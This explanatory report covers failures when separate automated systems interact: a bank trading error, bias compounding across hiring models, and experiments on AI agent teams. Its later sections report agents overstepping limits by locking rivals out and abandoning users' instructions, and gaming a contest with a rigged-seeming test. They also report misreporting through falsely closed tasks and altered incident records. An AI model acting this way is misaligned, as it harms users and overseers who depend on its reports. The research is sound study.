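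The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by fixed limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
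| Sent on to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival there | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The checks blocked about 94% of the error, but the remaining $24.6 billion was more than 400 times what the trader meant to sell.

Missing market data weakened two of the checks at once. One field on the trader's screen should have displayed the basket's value, but without a price for the index it multiplied the 58 million units by −1. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked like the right number of dollars, and continued. Another check should have warned that the basket exceeded $100 million, but it couldn't calculate the total either and showed only a message that the value was unavailable. Two independent checks that each fail on one day in fifty fail together on about one day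 in 2,500, but if both fail whenever the same data are missing, the second adds no protection on those days.

The warning about the basket was also hard to find because it was near the bottom of a list of 711 messages, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. With one click, the trader could override every warning that wasn't a fixed limit. A final box did show the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

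The fixed limits worked as Citigroup had set them, but they applied to one stock at a time. An order to sell up to $2 billion of a single stock could pass, and 291 such orders could pass together. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the value of a whole basket since 2013, but Citigroup had not installed that limit in London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one eleven days after the incident, so technical difficulty explains little of the nine-year delay.

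Another check in the trading system suspended orders for a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the error, this check suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%.

People were supposed to catch whatever the software let through. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When European markets fell, that desk phoned colleagues and searched the news for the cause, not realizing that Citigroup was responsible. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the covering desk twenty minutes after the trader had found the mistake and canceled the orders. The team got no reply and followed up four hours later.

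The trader had time to find the mistake because the algorithm selling the shares was designed to spread each order over the rest of the day. In about fourteen minutes, it sold less than 1% of what it had received. Citigroup lost $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) also criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately but not testing how trades flowed through several of them. The notice describes a smaller failure in May 2018 that exposed a similar gap. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Citigroup's monitoring tool didn't link the two orders,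 so staff saw the rejected purchase, split it up and bought 2 million shares. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

Most of Citigroup's failures in 2022 began with a typing error, so the case is weak evidence about models pursuing conflicting goals. It is stronger evidence that adding checks doesn't ensure safety if the checks depend on the same data or examine only parts of an order.

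### What slower businesses can use

Firms with slower models can also use a shared limit. Calder could cap the number of heaters it may have in stock and on order, whichever model places the order. But the cap must not rise with a number that the models inflate. A cap of ten weeks of ordinary full-price sales would be 1,000 heaters, which would block the order for 5,000. If Calder used ten weeks of recent sales instead, the promotion would raise the cap to 9,000 and the order would go through. The fund company's program in 2010 had the same flaw, because it used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, and its own sales helped to raise that volume.

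Limits also need to trigger an action. Knight's $2 million limit did nothing when the firm exceeded it, and Citigroup's traders could click past their warnings. At Calder, an order above the cap could wait until a named person had looked at the discount calendar and the advertising plan.

Halts are harder for a retailer to copy. A trading firm can usually stop sending orders and deal with its existing positions, but a retailer always needs prices. If Calder switches off its pricing model in the middle of a promotion, the discount may stay in place, and if it switches off the program that schedules shifts, the warehouse may have no staff. Each model therefore needs a fallback, such as a standard price list or last month's schedule, and Calder has to check that its other models can work with that fallback. Knight's failed repair is a good reason to rehearse rolling back a change as well as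 launching it.

Someone also has to be responsible for code and settings that nobody is working on. Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years after its last use, and Citigroup's emergency threshold stayed in place for two years without review. A retailer might have an old markdown script that still reads a shared product file, and the script could start cutting prices again if a new team reuses one of the file's columns. An organization could give every temporary setting an expiry date and all unused code an owner who must renew or delete it. These measures would take little effort and would work regardless of how fast the models run.

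Whether an organization needs automatic reactions within seconds depends on how fast its systems can cause harm. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so even an attentive manager would have been too slow. Calder had three weeks of unusual sales before it ordered more heaters and another four weeks before they arrived, so a weekly meeting between the teams could have caught the mistake.

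But slow failures can be harder to recognize. Citigroup's trader spotted the error within minutes because the bank's risk system showed a large and growing position when the trader expected the opposite. Calder has no comparable figure for applicants whom its hiring model wrongly ranks low, so more time helps only if somebody measures the right outcome. When a decision is expensive to reverse, a firm can gain some time by acting gradually. Citigroup's algorithm sold gradually, and Calder could split a large order into several smaller batches.

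## Can people be treated unfairly when every model passes its own test?

So far, the firms have borne most of the losses, but Calder's promotion also affected who got the packing jobs. Job applicants often pass through several models in a row. Each model can pass its own team's bias test even when the whole sequence rejects far more people from one group than from another.

### One applicant, four models

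Suppose Dana lives near Calder's warehouse and would make a good packer. An advertising model decides whether she sees the job ad. If she applies, the hiring model ranks her résumé, and an assessment model scores her on a timed exercise. A scheduling model then compares her available hours with the open shifts, and Calder offers her a job only if they match.

American employers often check selection steps with the four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get through, and its selection ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure excludes one group disproportionately. This is only a rule of thumb. With 20 applicants, a ratio of 0.75 may be due to chance, and with 20,000, a ratio of 0.85 may reflect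 a real difference that matters.

Suppose 1,000 suitable people from each of two groups, A and B, live near the warehouse, and everyone who sees the advertisement applies. Dana belongs to group B.

| Stage | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Ratio | Left in group A | Left in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 60% | 51% | 0.85 | 600 | 510 |
| Résumé ranking | 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 | 300 | 217 |
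| Assessment | 40% | 34% | 0.85 | 120 | 74 |
| Scheduling | 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 | 60 | 31 |

All four models pass, but the ratio falls to about 0.72 after the second stage and to about 0.52 for the whole process (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). This can happen even if the models don't react to one another.

Calder's own records would make the gap look smaller. People who never saw the advertisement never applied, so the firm would count only the 600 and 510 people who did apply and calculate a ratio of 0.61.

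Multiplying the ratios gives the exact final ratio if each one was measured on the people who reached that stage. If the teams instead test their models separately on a general sample of applicants, the result may be wrong, because the earlier models change who reaches the later ones. Suppose everyone in group A passes every test, and each model, tested alone, rejects 15 of every 100 people in group B. If all four models reject the same 15, perhaps because of gaps in their work history, 85 get through and the final ratio is 0.85. If each model rejects a different 15, only 40 get through and the ratio is 0.40. The figure of 0.52 applies if the rejections are independent. When group A loses people too, the range of possible ratios is even wider.

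The four test reports would look identical in all these cases. To tell the cases apart, Calder would have to follow the same people through every stage.

### Two fair models and one banner

Group averages can also hide unfairness between individuals. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems built from models that are each fair in isolation. They mainly used a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a task must have similar chances. Let *D*(*u*, *v*) measure, from 0 to 1, how much two people differ for that purpose, and let *pᵤ* and *pᵥ* be their chances of a positive result. A model is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

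|*pᵤ* − *pᵥ*| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

Two equally qualified applicants must therefore have the same chance. The definition is only as good as the measure *D*, and for most jobs people would disagree about what *D* should be.

Suppose Calder's website has one banner, which can carry either a job advertisement or a product advertisement. Dana and Omar are equally qualified, so the model for job advertisements asks for the banner 80% of the time for each of them. Dana has just moved house, so the marketing model wants to show her furniture 70% of the time, but Omar only 10%. That is fair too, since they differ as customers. If the marketing model has priority, their chances of seeing the job are

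Dana: (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24

Omar: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

Omar is three times as likely to see it, although the job model treats them identically.

Giving the job model priority would move the problem to the other task. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are individually fair models whose combination is unfair, whatever rule decides who gets the slot. This existence proof doesn't establish how often real models behave this way. But they also cite Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that an advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because demand for certain groups' attention was high.

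Their remedy is to choose a task at random before either model evaluates the visitor. If Calder tosses a coin for each banner, Dana and Omar each have a 0.4 chance of seeing the job advertisement. Neither team has to change its model or coordinate with the other. The drawback is wasted space, since Omar's banner would be empty 55% of the time instead of 18%.

A more obvious repair, raising bids for women, can equalize the totals by gender and still leave some women out. Suppose 40 of every 100 qualified women are new mothers, and the marketing model always wins the banners shown to them. The job advertisement reaches 60% of qualified men and 60% of the other women, which is only 36% of all qualified women. The hiring team then raises its bids for women until it reaches every one who isn't a new mother. The advertisement now reaches 60% of women and 60% of men, so it passes a test by gender,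 but no new mother has seen it. Dwork and Ilvento describe a case of this kind and note that an employer may have no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect it. The marketing team could have that information while the hiring team's auditors do not.

Later researchers objected to requiring fairness separately for every task. According to *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019), an advertiser can get around the requirement by posing as several smaller advertisers. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) adds that the requirement can conflict with users' welfare. In some constructed examples, every user is worse off than under an allocation that breaks the rule. Both papers instead use compositional fairness, which combines fair treatment within each category of advertisement with a separate guarantee across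 categories. In the 2020 version, users pick a few categories that matter to them. If Dana picked jobs, furniture ads would no longer displace her job ads.

Hiring also differs from a banner because an applicant has to pass every stage. If one applicant has a 90% chance of passing each of four stages and another has an 80% chance, their chances of passing all four are 66% and 41%. A gap of 10 percentage points at each stage becomes a gap of 25 points overall. Applicants can also lose out because of timing. If Calder fills jobs as applications arrive, people who hear about them late may find none left, however fairly the hiring model would have ranked them.

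Dwork and Ilvento also showed that parts which look unfair individually can combine into a fair system. One model's test result therefore cannot prove that the whole system is fair or unfair.

### Who sees a job advertisement

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Muhammad Ali and colleagues, tested Facebook advertising with real campaigns. The researchers bought ads for 11 kinds of job, targeted each at the same broad audience, and used Facebook's reports to see who received them. Facebook reported gender but not race, so they used voter records to build audiences in which a person's region indicated their race. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

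Facebook's delivery system auctioned each space and predicted how relevant an advertisement would be to each user. The researchers found that budget and content each affected the skew. Smaller budgets reached a larger share of men, probably because other advertisers were bidding up the price of women's attention, much as the marketing model did with Dana's banner. To isolate the effect of the predictions, the researchers made some pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read it. The audiences remained skewed, which means Facebook's automatic predictions must have caused at least some of the skew, regardless of how users responded to the pictures.

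An ad's audience can be skewed without being unfair, since people differ in their qualifications. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann accounted for this by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different gender mixes. They still found a skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, so automated delivery doesn't inevitably produce one.

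Facebook's system has changed since the 2019 study. That year the company agreed to stop letting employers target by age, gender or zip code, but this didn't address how the system chose which eligible people saw an advertisement. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a housing case with the Justice Department and agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts bids to bring the makeup of the two groups closer. Meta later extended the system to jobs and credit. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that it reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The 2019 percentages are therefore a poor guide to who sees a job advertisement on Facebook today.

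### Language models in hiring

Most recent research on language models in hiring examines one stage at a time. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyzed a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan, in which three language models produced about 9 million scores for invented candidates for a range of jobs. The candidates in each set of 80 were equally qualified but had different social identities. Wilson and Caliskan had found a significant preference for names associated with white people in 85% of their tests. An employer can't use that percentage to calculate a ratio for the whole hiring process, because it measures how often a bias was detectable rather than how many fewer people would get through. The re-analysis starts instead from the severity of the consequences of screening.

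*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports selection ratios by gender, race and combinations of the two. It used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs to compare general-purpose language models with the researchers' own commercial hiring model. The commercial model ranked a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general-purpose models. Its results were also more equal across groups, though the researchers had an obvious interest in their own model doing better. Even an excellent selection ratio at this stage would be only one factor in Dana's chances.

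*Better Together* (2025) comes closest to studying a whole process. It describes two field experiments on hiring in four stages: an application, an interview with an AI system, a recruiter's shortlist and an interview with a hiring manager. One experiment randomized which applicants got the AI interview, and the other varied whether the recruiter saw the AI's report. The hiring managers didn't know which treatment each applicant had received, so their decisions are a useful check on the earlier stages.

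The recruiter's access to the report affects the multiplication because the two stages may no longer be independent. A recruiter who trusts the report may reject the same people it marked down, so the two stages would exclude fewer people than independent stages would, while one who distrusts it may reject a different set. To measure the effect on fairness, a firm could vary both the interview and the report in one experiment, then compare how many people from each group got a job.

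### Leave and attendance at Amazon

Separate systems can also treat people unfairly after they are hired. *Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem* (2021), a New York Times investigation by Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford, examined how Amazon handled medical and parental leave. It drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

The best-documented failure concerns pay. A warehouse worker in Oklahoma noticed that she was paid $90 less than the $540 she was due while on leave, and eventually wrote to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Her email prompted an internal investigation. According to its confidential report, Amazon had underpaid people on leave for at least a year and a half, and the error may have affected as many as 179 other warehouses.

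The evidence on dismissals is mainly testimony. Current and former human resources staff, some of them anonymous, told the reporters that the attendance software had wrongly marked people with medical problems and other crises as no-shows, and that Amazon had then fired them. The reporters also found that the leave system ran on a patchwork of programs that often didn't exchange information. In internal messages, administrators called the systems "prone to delay and error".

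One program probably held the approved leave while the attendance program recorded an unexplained absence, and the dismissal process acted on the absences. Each could have worked as intended on the records it had. This is an inference, because the reporting doesn't trace individual cases through the software. Missing doctors' notes and overloaded staff who were hard to reach also contributed.

Amazon told the newspaper that it was still identifying and repaying underpaid workers. Bethany Reyes, whom the company had recently put in charge of fixing the leave system, called wrongful dismissals the most dire issue possible. Amazon said it was hiring hundreds of people and connecting its systems.

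As far as the reporting shows, these were ordinary databases and rules, not learned models. Amazon's treatment of its Flex delivery drivers, who are contractors, is closer to a case involving learned models. Spencer Soper reported for Bloomberg in *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) that algorithms rated the drivers and automated emails ended their contracts, sometimes after problems outside the drivers' control, such as locked apartment buildings. Amazon called the complaints anecdotal and said it investigated all appeals. Soper's story is about a rating system's judgments, whereas the leave failures seem to have come from gaps between records.

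Such gaps are hard to find with an accuracy test. Suppose a firm has 100,000 workers, 2,000 of them on leave, and 2% of leave approvals never reach the attendance program. The program wrongly marks 40 people absent, but its records are still 99.96% accurate. All 40 are ill, injured or caring for someone. A better test would compare the leave and attendance records before anyone loses pay or a job.

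### The whole process and the single stage

The main American law against job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the law covers practices that look neutral but exclude one group disproportionately without a sufficient business reason. This is called disparate impact, and it doesn't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate.

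The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures start with the total selection process. If it has an adverse impact, the employer should examine the parts, which the agencies usually leave alone otherwise. The final result determines who gets the jobs, and starting there spares employers from justifying every step when that result is balanced. Calder would fail this first check, with a ratio of 0.61 even without the advertising.

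*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) had the opposite pattern. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 13.5% of the white candidates, and argued that this final result was a complete defense. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, because Title VII protects individuals, and a fair overall result does not help a candidate whom an unfair test has already excluded.

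An employer that checks only the overall result could therefore miss a case like Teal, and one that checks only the individual stages could miss a case like Calder's. Plaintiffs face a related difficulty, because they must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, plaintiffs can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out these steps.

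Dana's lawyers would have to challenge the stages separately, and each has a ratio of 0.85. Gaps of that size can still be statistically significant if there are enough applicants. Title VII lets a court treat a process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. That exception might cover a firm with tangled or missing records, but probably not Calder if it kept the results of each stage.

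The Trump administration has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges*, 2025). One of those charges came from a former Amazon delivery driver, who alleged that strict delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks. She sued the agency for closing the investigation (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026) but lost in November 2025 (Duane Morris, *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path*, 2025).

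On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would require plaintiffs to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, "not external factors or other employer practices". That requirement would be especially hard to meet when several models contribute to one result. If a court adopted it, Calder could answer a challenge to any one model by arguing that the other three caused most of the final gap.

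The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still be liable. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says people can still bring private claims and claims under state law. Applicants have also sued a vendor of screening software in *Mobley v. Workday*.

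The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. Its regulatory agenda includes a proposal to do so, according to Ogletree Deakins, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII or overturn Teal. The EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 agenda that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

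DirectEmployers (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government renewed its approval of the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements until June 2029. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* warns that employers may be tempted to cut back their four-fifths calculations because federal scrutiny has eased. For a firm with several hiring models, cutting back these calculations would save little money and remove one of the few checks that cover all the models together.

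## What do AI agents do when one firm gives them separate jobs?

A pricing model can only set prices, and a hiring model can only rank applicants. AI agents can also send messages, edit shared records and request work from other agents, so agents with separate jobs have more ways to affect one another. Unlike a pricing formula, they can also detect a conflict and try to resolve it.

Researchers have tested three arrangements of agents. In a team, the agents know about one another and work towards one goal. In a conflict, their instructions can't all be carried out. In the third arrangement, the agents are unaware of one another because nobody has told them who else is using the same files or computers, or serving the same customers. A firm's separately deployed models are mostly unaware of one another, and their goals sometimes conflict. Most of the experiments study teams, so the best evidence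 is about the arrangement least like Calder's.

### A consultancy staffed by copies of one model

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to teams of agents and to single agents running on the same language model. In ten of the tasks, a client asked a simulated consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based each request on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency, so the most profitable answer was often close to conduct that a regulator had called illegal. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to imagine a discussion among them.

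The other two tasks were for a software team whose project manager divided the work among coders. One was to build a news recommender from data in which false stories attracted more views. The other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business and ethics criteria. The business criteria came from consulting competitions and included innovation and how easily the client could act on the advice. The ethics criteria covered eight matters, such as dignity and discrimination, and came from the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. A low ethics score therefore means that a proposal departed from Anthropic's specification, not necessarily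 that it was unethical by other standards. The researchers evaluated the software without a language model, by running it on new data and counting views, false stories, costs and missed sepsis cases.

In the main tests, which used Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business but worse on ethics than single agents, on average. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and added a plan to minimize attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35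 for ethics.

A language model might give higher marks to cautious wording, so the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. Their mean ethics rating was 0.38 for proposals from teams and 0.72 for those from single agents. The language model had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the crowdworkers' ratings also showed a gap, though a somewhat smaller one. The crowdworkers were not experts in ethics or law, and they agreed only moderately with the language model on individual proposals.

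Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. When the researchers removed all refusals, the gap shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale, so refusals accounted for less than a quarter of it.

### Narrow jobs and ignored objections

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. First, dividing the work narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that searched the web or projected revenue did their tasks without mentioning any. Second, constraints that the manager left out of a subtask tended to disappear from the work. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while teams mostly used a language model alone. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't know an organization's standards of conduct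 unless somebody supplies them, so each handover is another chance to leave them out.

The other reason is that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the objectors out of later messages. The communications director heard mostly from agents willing to continue. In one run of the news task, a coder wrote a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another coder to approve it. The second coder had built a more balanced ranking, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

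Only the narrowing applies to ordinary models. Calder's pricing model can't raise objections, so the operations model has none to ignore. But the operations model does have a narrow job, and nobody included the well-being of night-shift packers in its measure.

### Newer models, uneven results

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table gives the team's ethics score minus the single agent's.

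| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly closed in two settings. In the third, the newer model raised team and single-agent scores equally, by about 0.21, so the gap remained.

Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap between teams and single agents. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team. Teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so a single agent was much more effective. OpenAI may not have trained its models to follow rules like Anthropic's, but when the researchers used criteria from OpenAI's own specification, a gap still appeared in only some scenarios. The study shows that a team can behave worse than a single agent running the same model, but it doesn't establish that teams usually do.

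A follow-up from November 2026 makes it harder to hope that better models will solve the problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested five Claude models on similar tasks, with one project manager and eight coders in each software team. In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the average cost would be at least

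(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Every program therefore had to give up some safety or some savings. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm could not have predicted these gaps by testing its agents singly or by testing a team on a different task.

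Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did discover it. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4, but this probably overstates their importance. A language model identified the behaviors from the transcripts, and although it had to support each finding with a quotation, the researchers had told it how each program performed, which could have influenced its judgment. The same behaviors explained the gap on the news task much less well.

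Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system also didn't reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one coder took charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any file. Calder has no natural candidate for such a role, because no project includes all four of its models.

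### Three agents and one codebase

These teams shared a task, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model had incompatible instructions. Each had four hours to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate interference. They often obstructed one another's work while protecting their own, and some shut the others out of the system. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and classified each run by how it ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop.

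With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes some runs in which one agent locked out the others and later reversed what it had done. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent, in its reasoning, looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor its own language. A manager might accept the outcome but would probably want to make the decision. In many other successful runs, the agents undid the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which is what a firm should want.

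Something similar could happen at Calder if the finance team told one agent to keep advertising below a monthly cap and the marketing team told another to keep the heater campaign running until the stock was gone. The agents could keep reversing each other's changes. Both instructions are reasonable, and more capable agents might only reverse the changes faster. To solve the problem, someone would have to decide which instruction takes priority.

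Anthropic also asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made many clashing changes, most of which never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Working separately is a sensible way to avoid conflict over software, but Calder's models can't do it because they share customers.

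### Many agents, one decision

Agents can harm one another even when their instructions are compatible. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often helps an agent if the others don't, but when all of them do it, the requests overwhelm the system. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules. A firm that owns the system could more simply limit how often each agent may ask.

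The agents flooded the queue partly because they all reacted in the same way. Copies of one model often make the same choice in situations where people tend to choose differently, even when they have a huge number of options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all settled on one strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward.

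Suppose ten Calder buyers each use an agent to book a delivery, and the warehouse has ten equally good time slots. If the agents chose at random, the busiest slot would usually get two or three trucks, but if they all reason that early on Tuesday is best, all ten trucks will arrive then. Each booking is good on its own, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem.

This risk depends on how much the agents have in common. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all run on Claude. Communication can also reduce the risk. A group of 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum specialized in different ways of finding security flaws, and together they found 266 flaws. But when agents in another test were asked to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of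 program, although they could have discussed it first. A firm whose pricing, purchasing and staffing agents all run on one company's model should not treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

Agents can also fail to use information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts available to all four pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In team theory's terms, the agents had a common goal and could send messages, but they often decided without using all the information. Calder's heater order is similar, since only the pricing model had a record that the discount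 was temporary. Connecting the models would help only if the operations model then gave that fact enough weight.

### Agents with departments

Two experiments with separate business roles come closer to Calder. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online retailer run by agents in standing roles, including a supply lead, a demand lead and a chief executive who approved decisions. All the agents received the same business data, but each could propose only certain actions. The researchers created ten problems, such as a defective supplier or a shortage of a shared part, and ran each one twice, for eight simulated weeks each time. The firm took the right action in 11 of the 20 runs and did part of what was needed in four more.

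In one case, six products were marked as out of stock although the warehouse had them. The supply lead noticed but couldn't put them back on sale, so it wrote to the demand lead, which relisted them. The demand lead already had the same data and the authority to relist them, but its plan for the week concerned other things. In another case, the supply lead found 19 products still on sale with no stock and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent back detailed replies full of data and marked the task as complete, but didn't pause any of the products.

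Shared data was therefore not enough, because the firm also needed one agent to notice the problem and another to act on the message. Zeng and colleagues didn't test a single agent in charge of everything, so we can't tell from the 11 successes whether the separate roles helped or hurt. They also ran each problem only twice, which is too few times to say much about any one problem.

The blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* compares five agents with separate jobs to a single agent in a simulated service company. The five agents were the heads of operations, finance, customer service, engineering and risk. An important customer had suffered an outage long enough to require a review and a credit. The finance agent wrote a note that mentioned the timing of a release but left out the decision that had caused the delay. The engineering agent worked from that note and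 dropped the decision altogether, and the operations agent updated the official record to match. As a result, the billing system's outage clock was stopped, as if the customer were owed nothing. All five agents received clear evidence of the cause in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. The single agent faced the same events and didn't make the error.

In this informal test, the author tried several scenarios in which the agents behaved well before finding ones in which they failed, so the result doesn't show how often such errors happen. But the way the error grew is plausible and doesn't require any agent to lie. Each agent summarized events for its own purposes, and the next treated that summary as complete.

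### Bosses, colleagues and memories

An agent's behavior also depends on its memory and the messages it receives. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 210 workplace tasks under 16 organizational settings. The tasks stayed the same across settings, but the supervisor could be supportive or press for speed, colleagues could recommend caution or shortcuts, and the agent's long-term memory could contain good or bitter experiences. The researchers counted three kinds of harm: disclosing information without permission, carrying out destructive operations and doing the assigned work badly.

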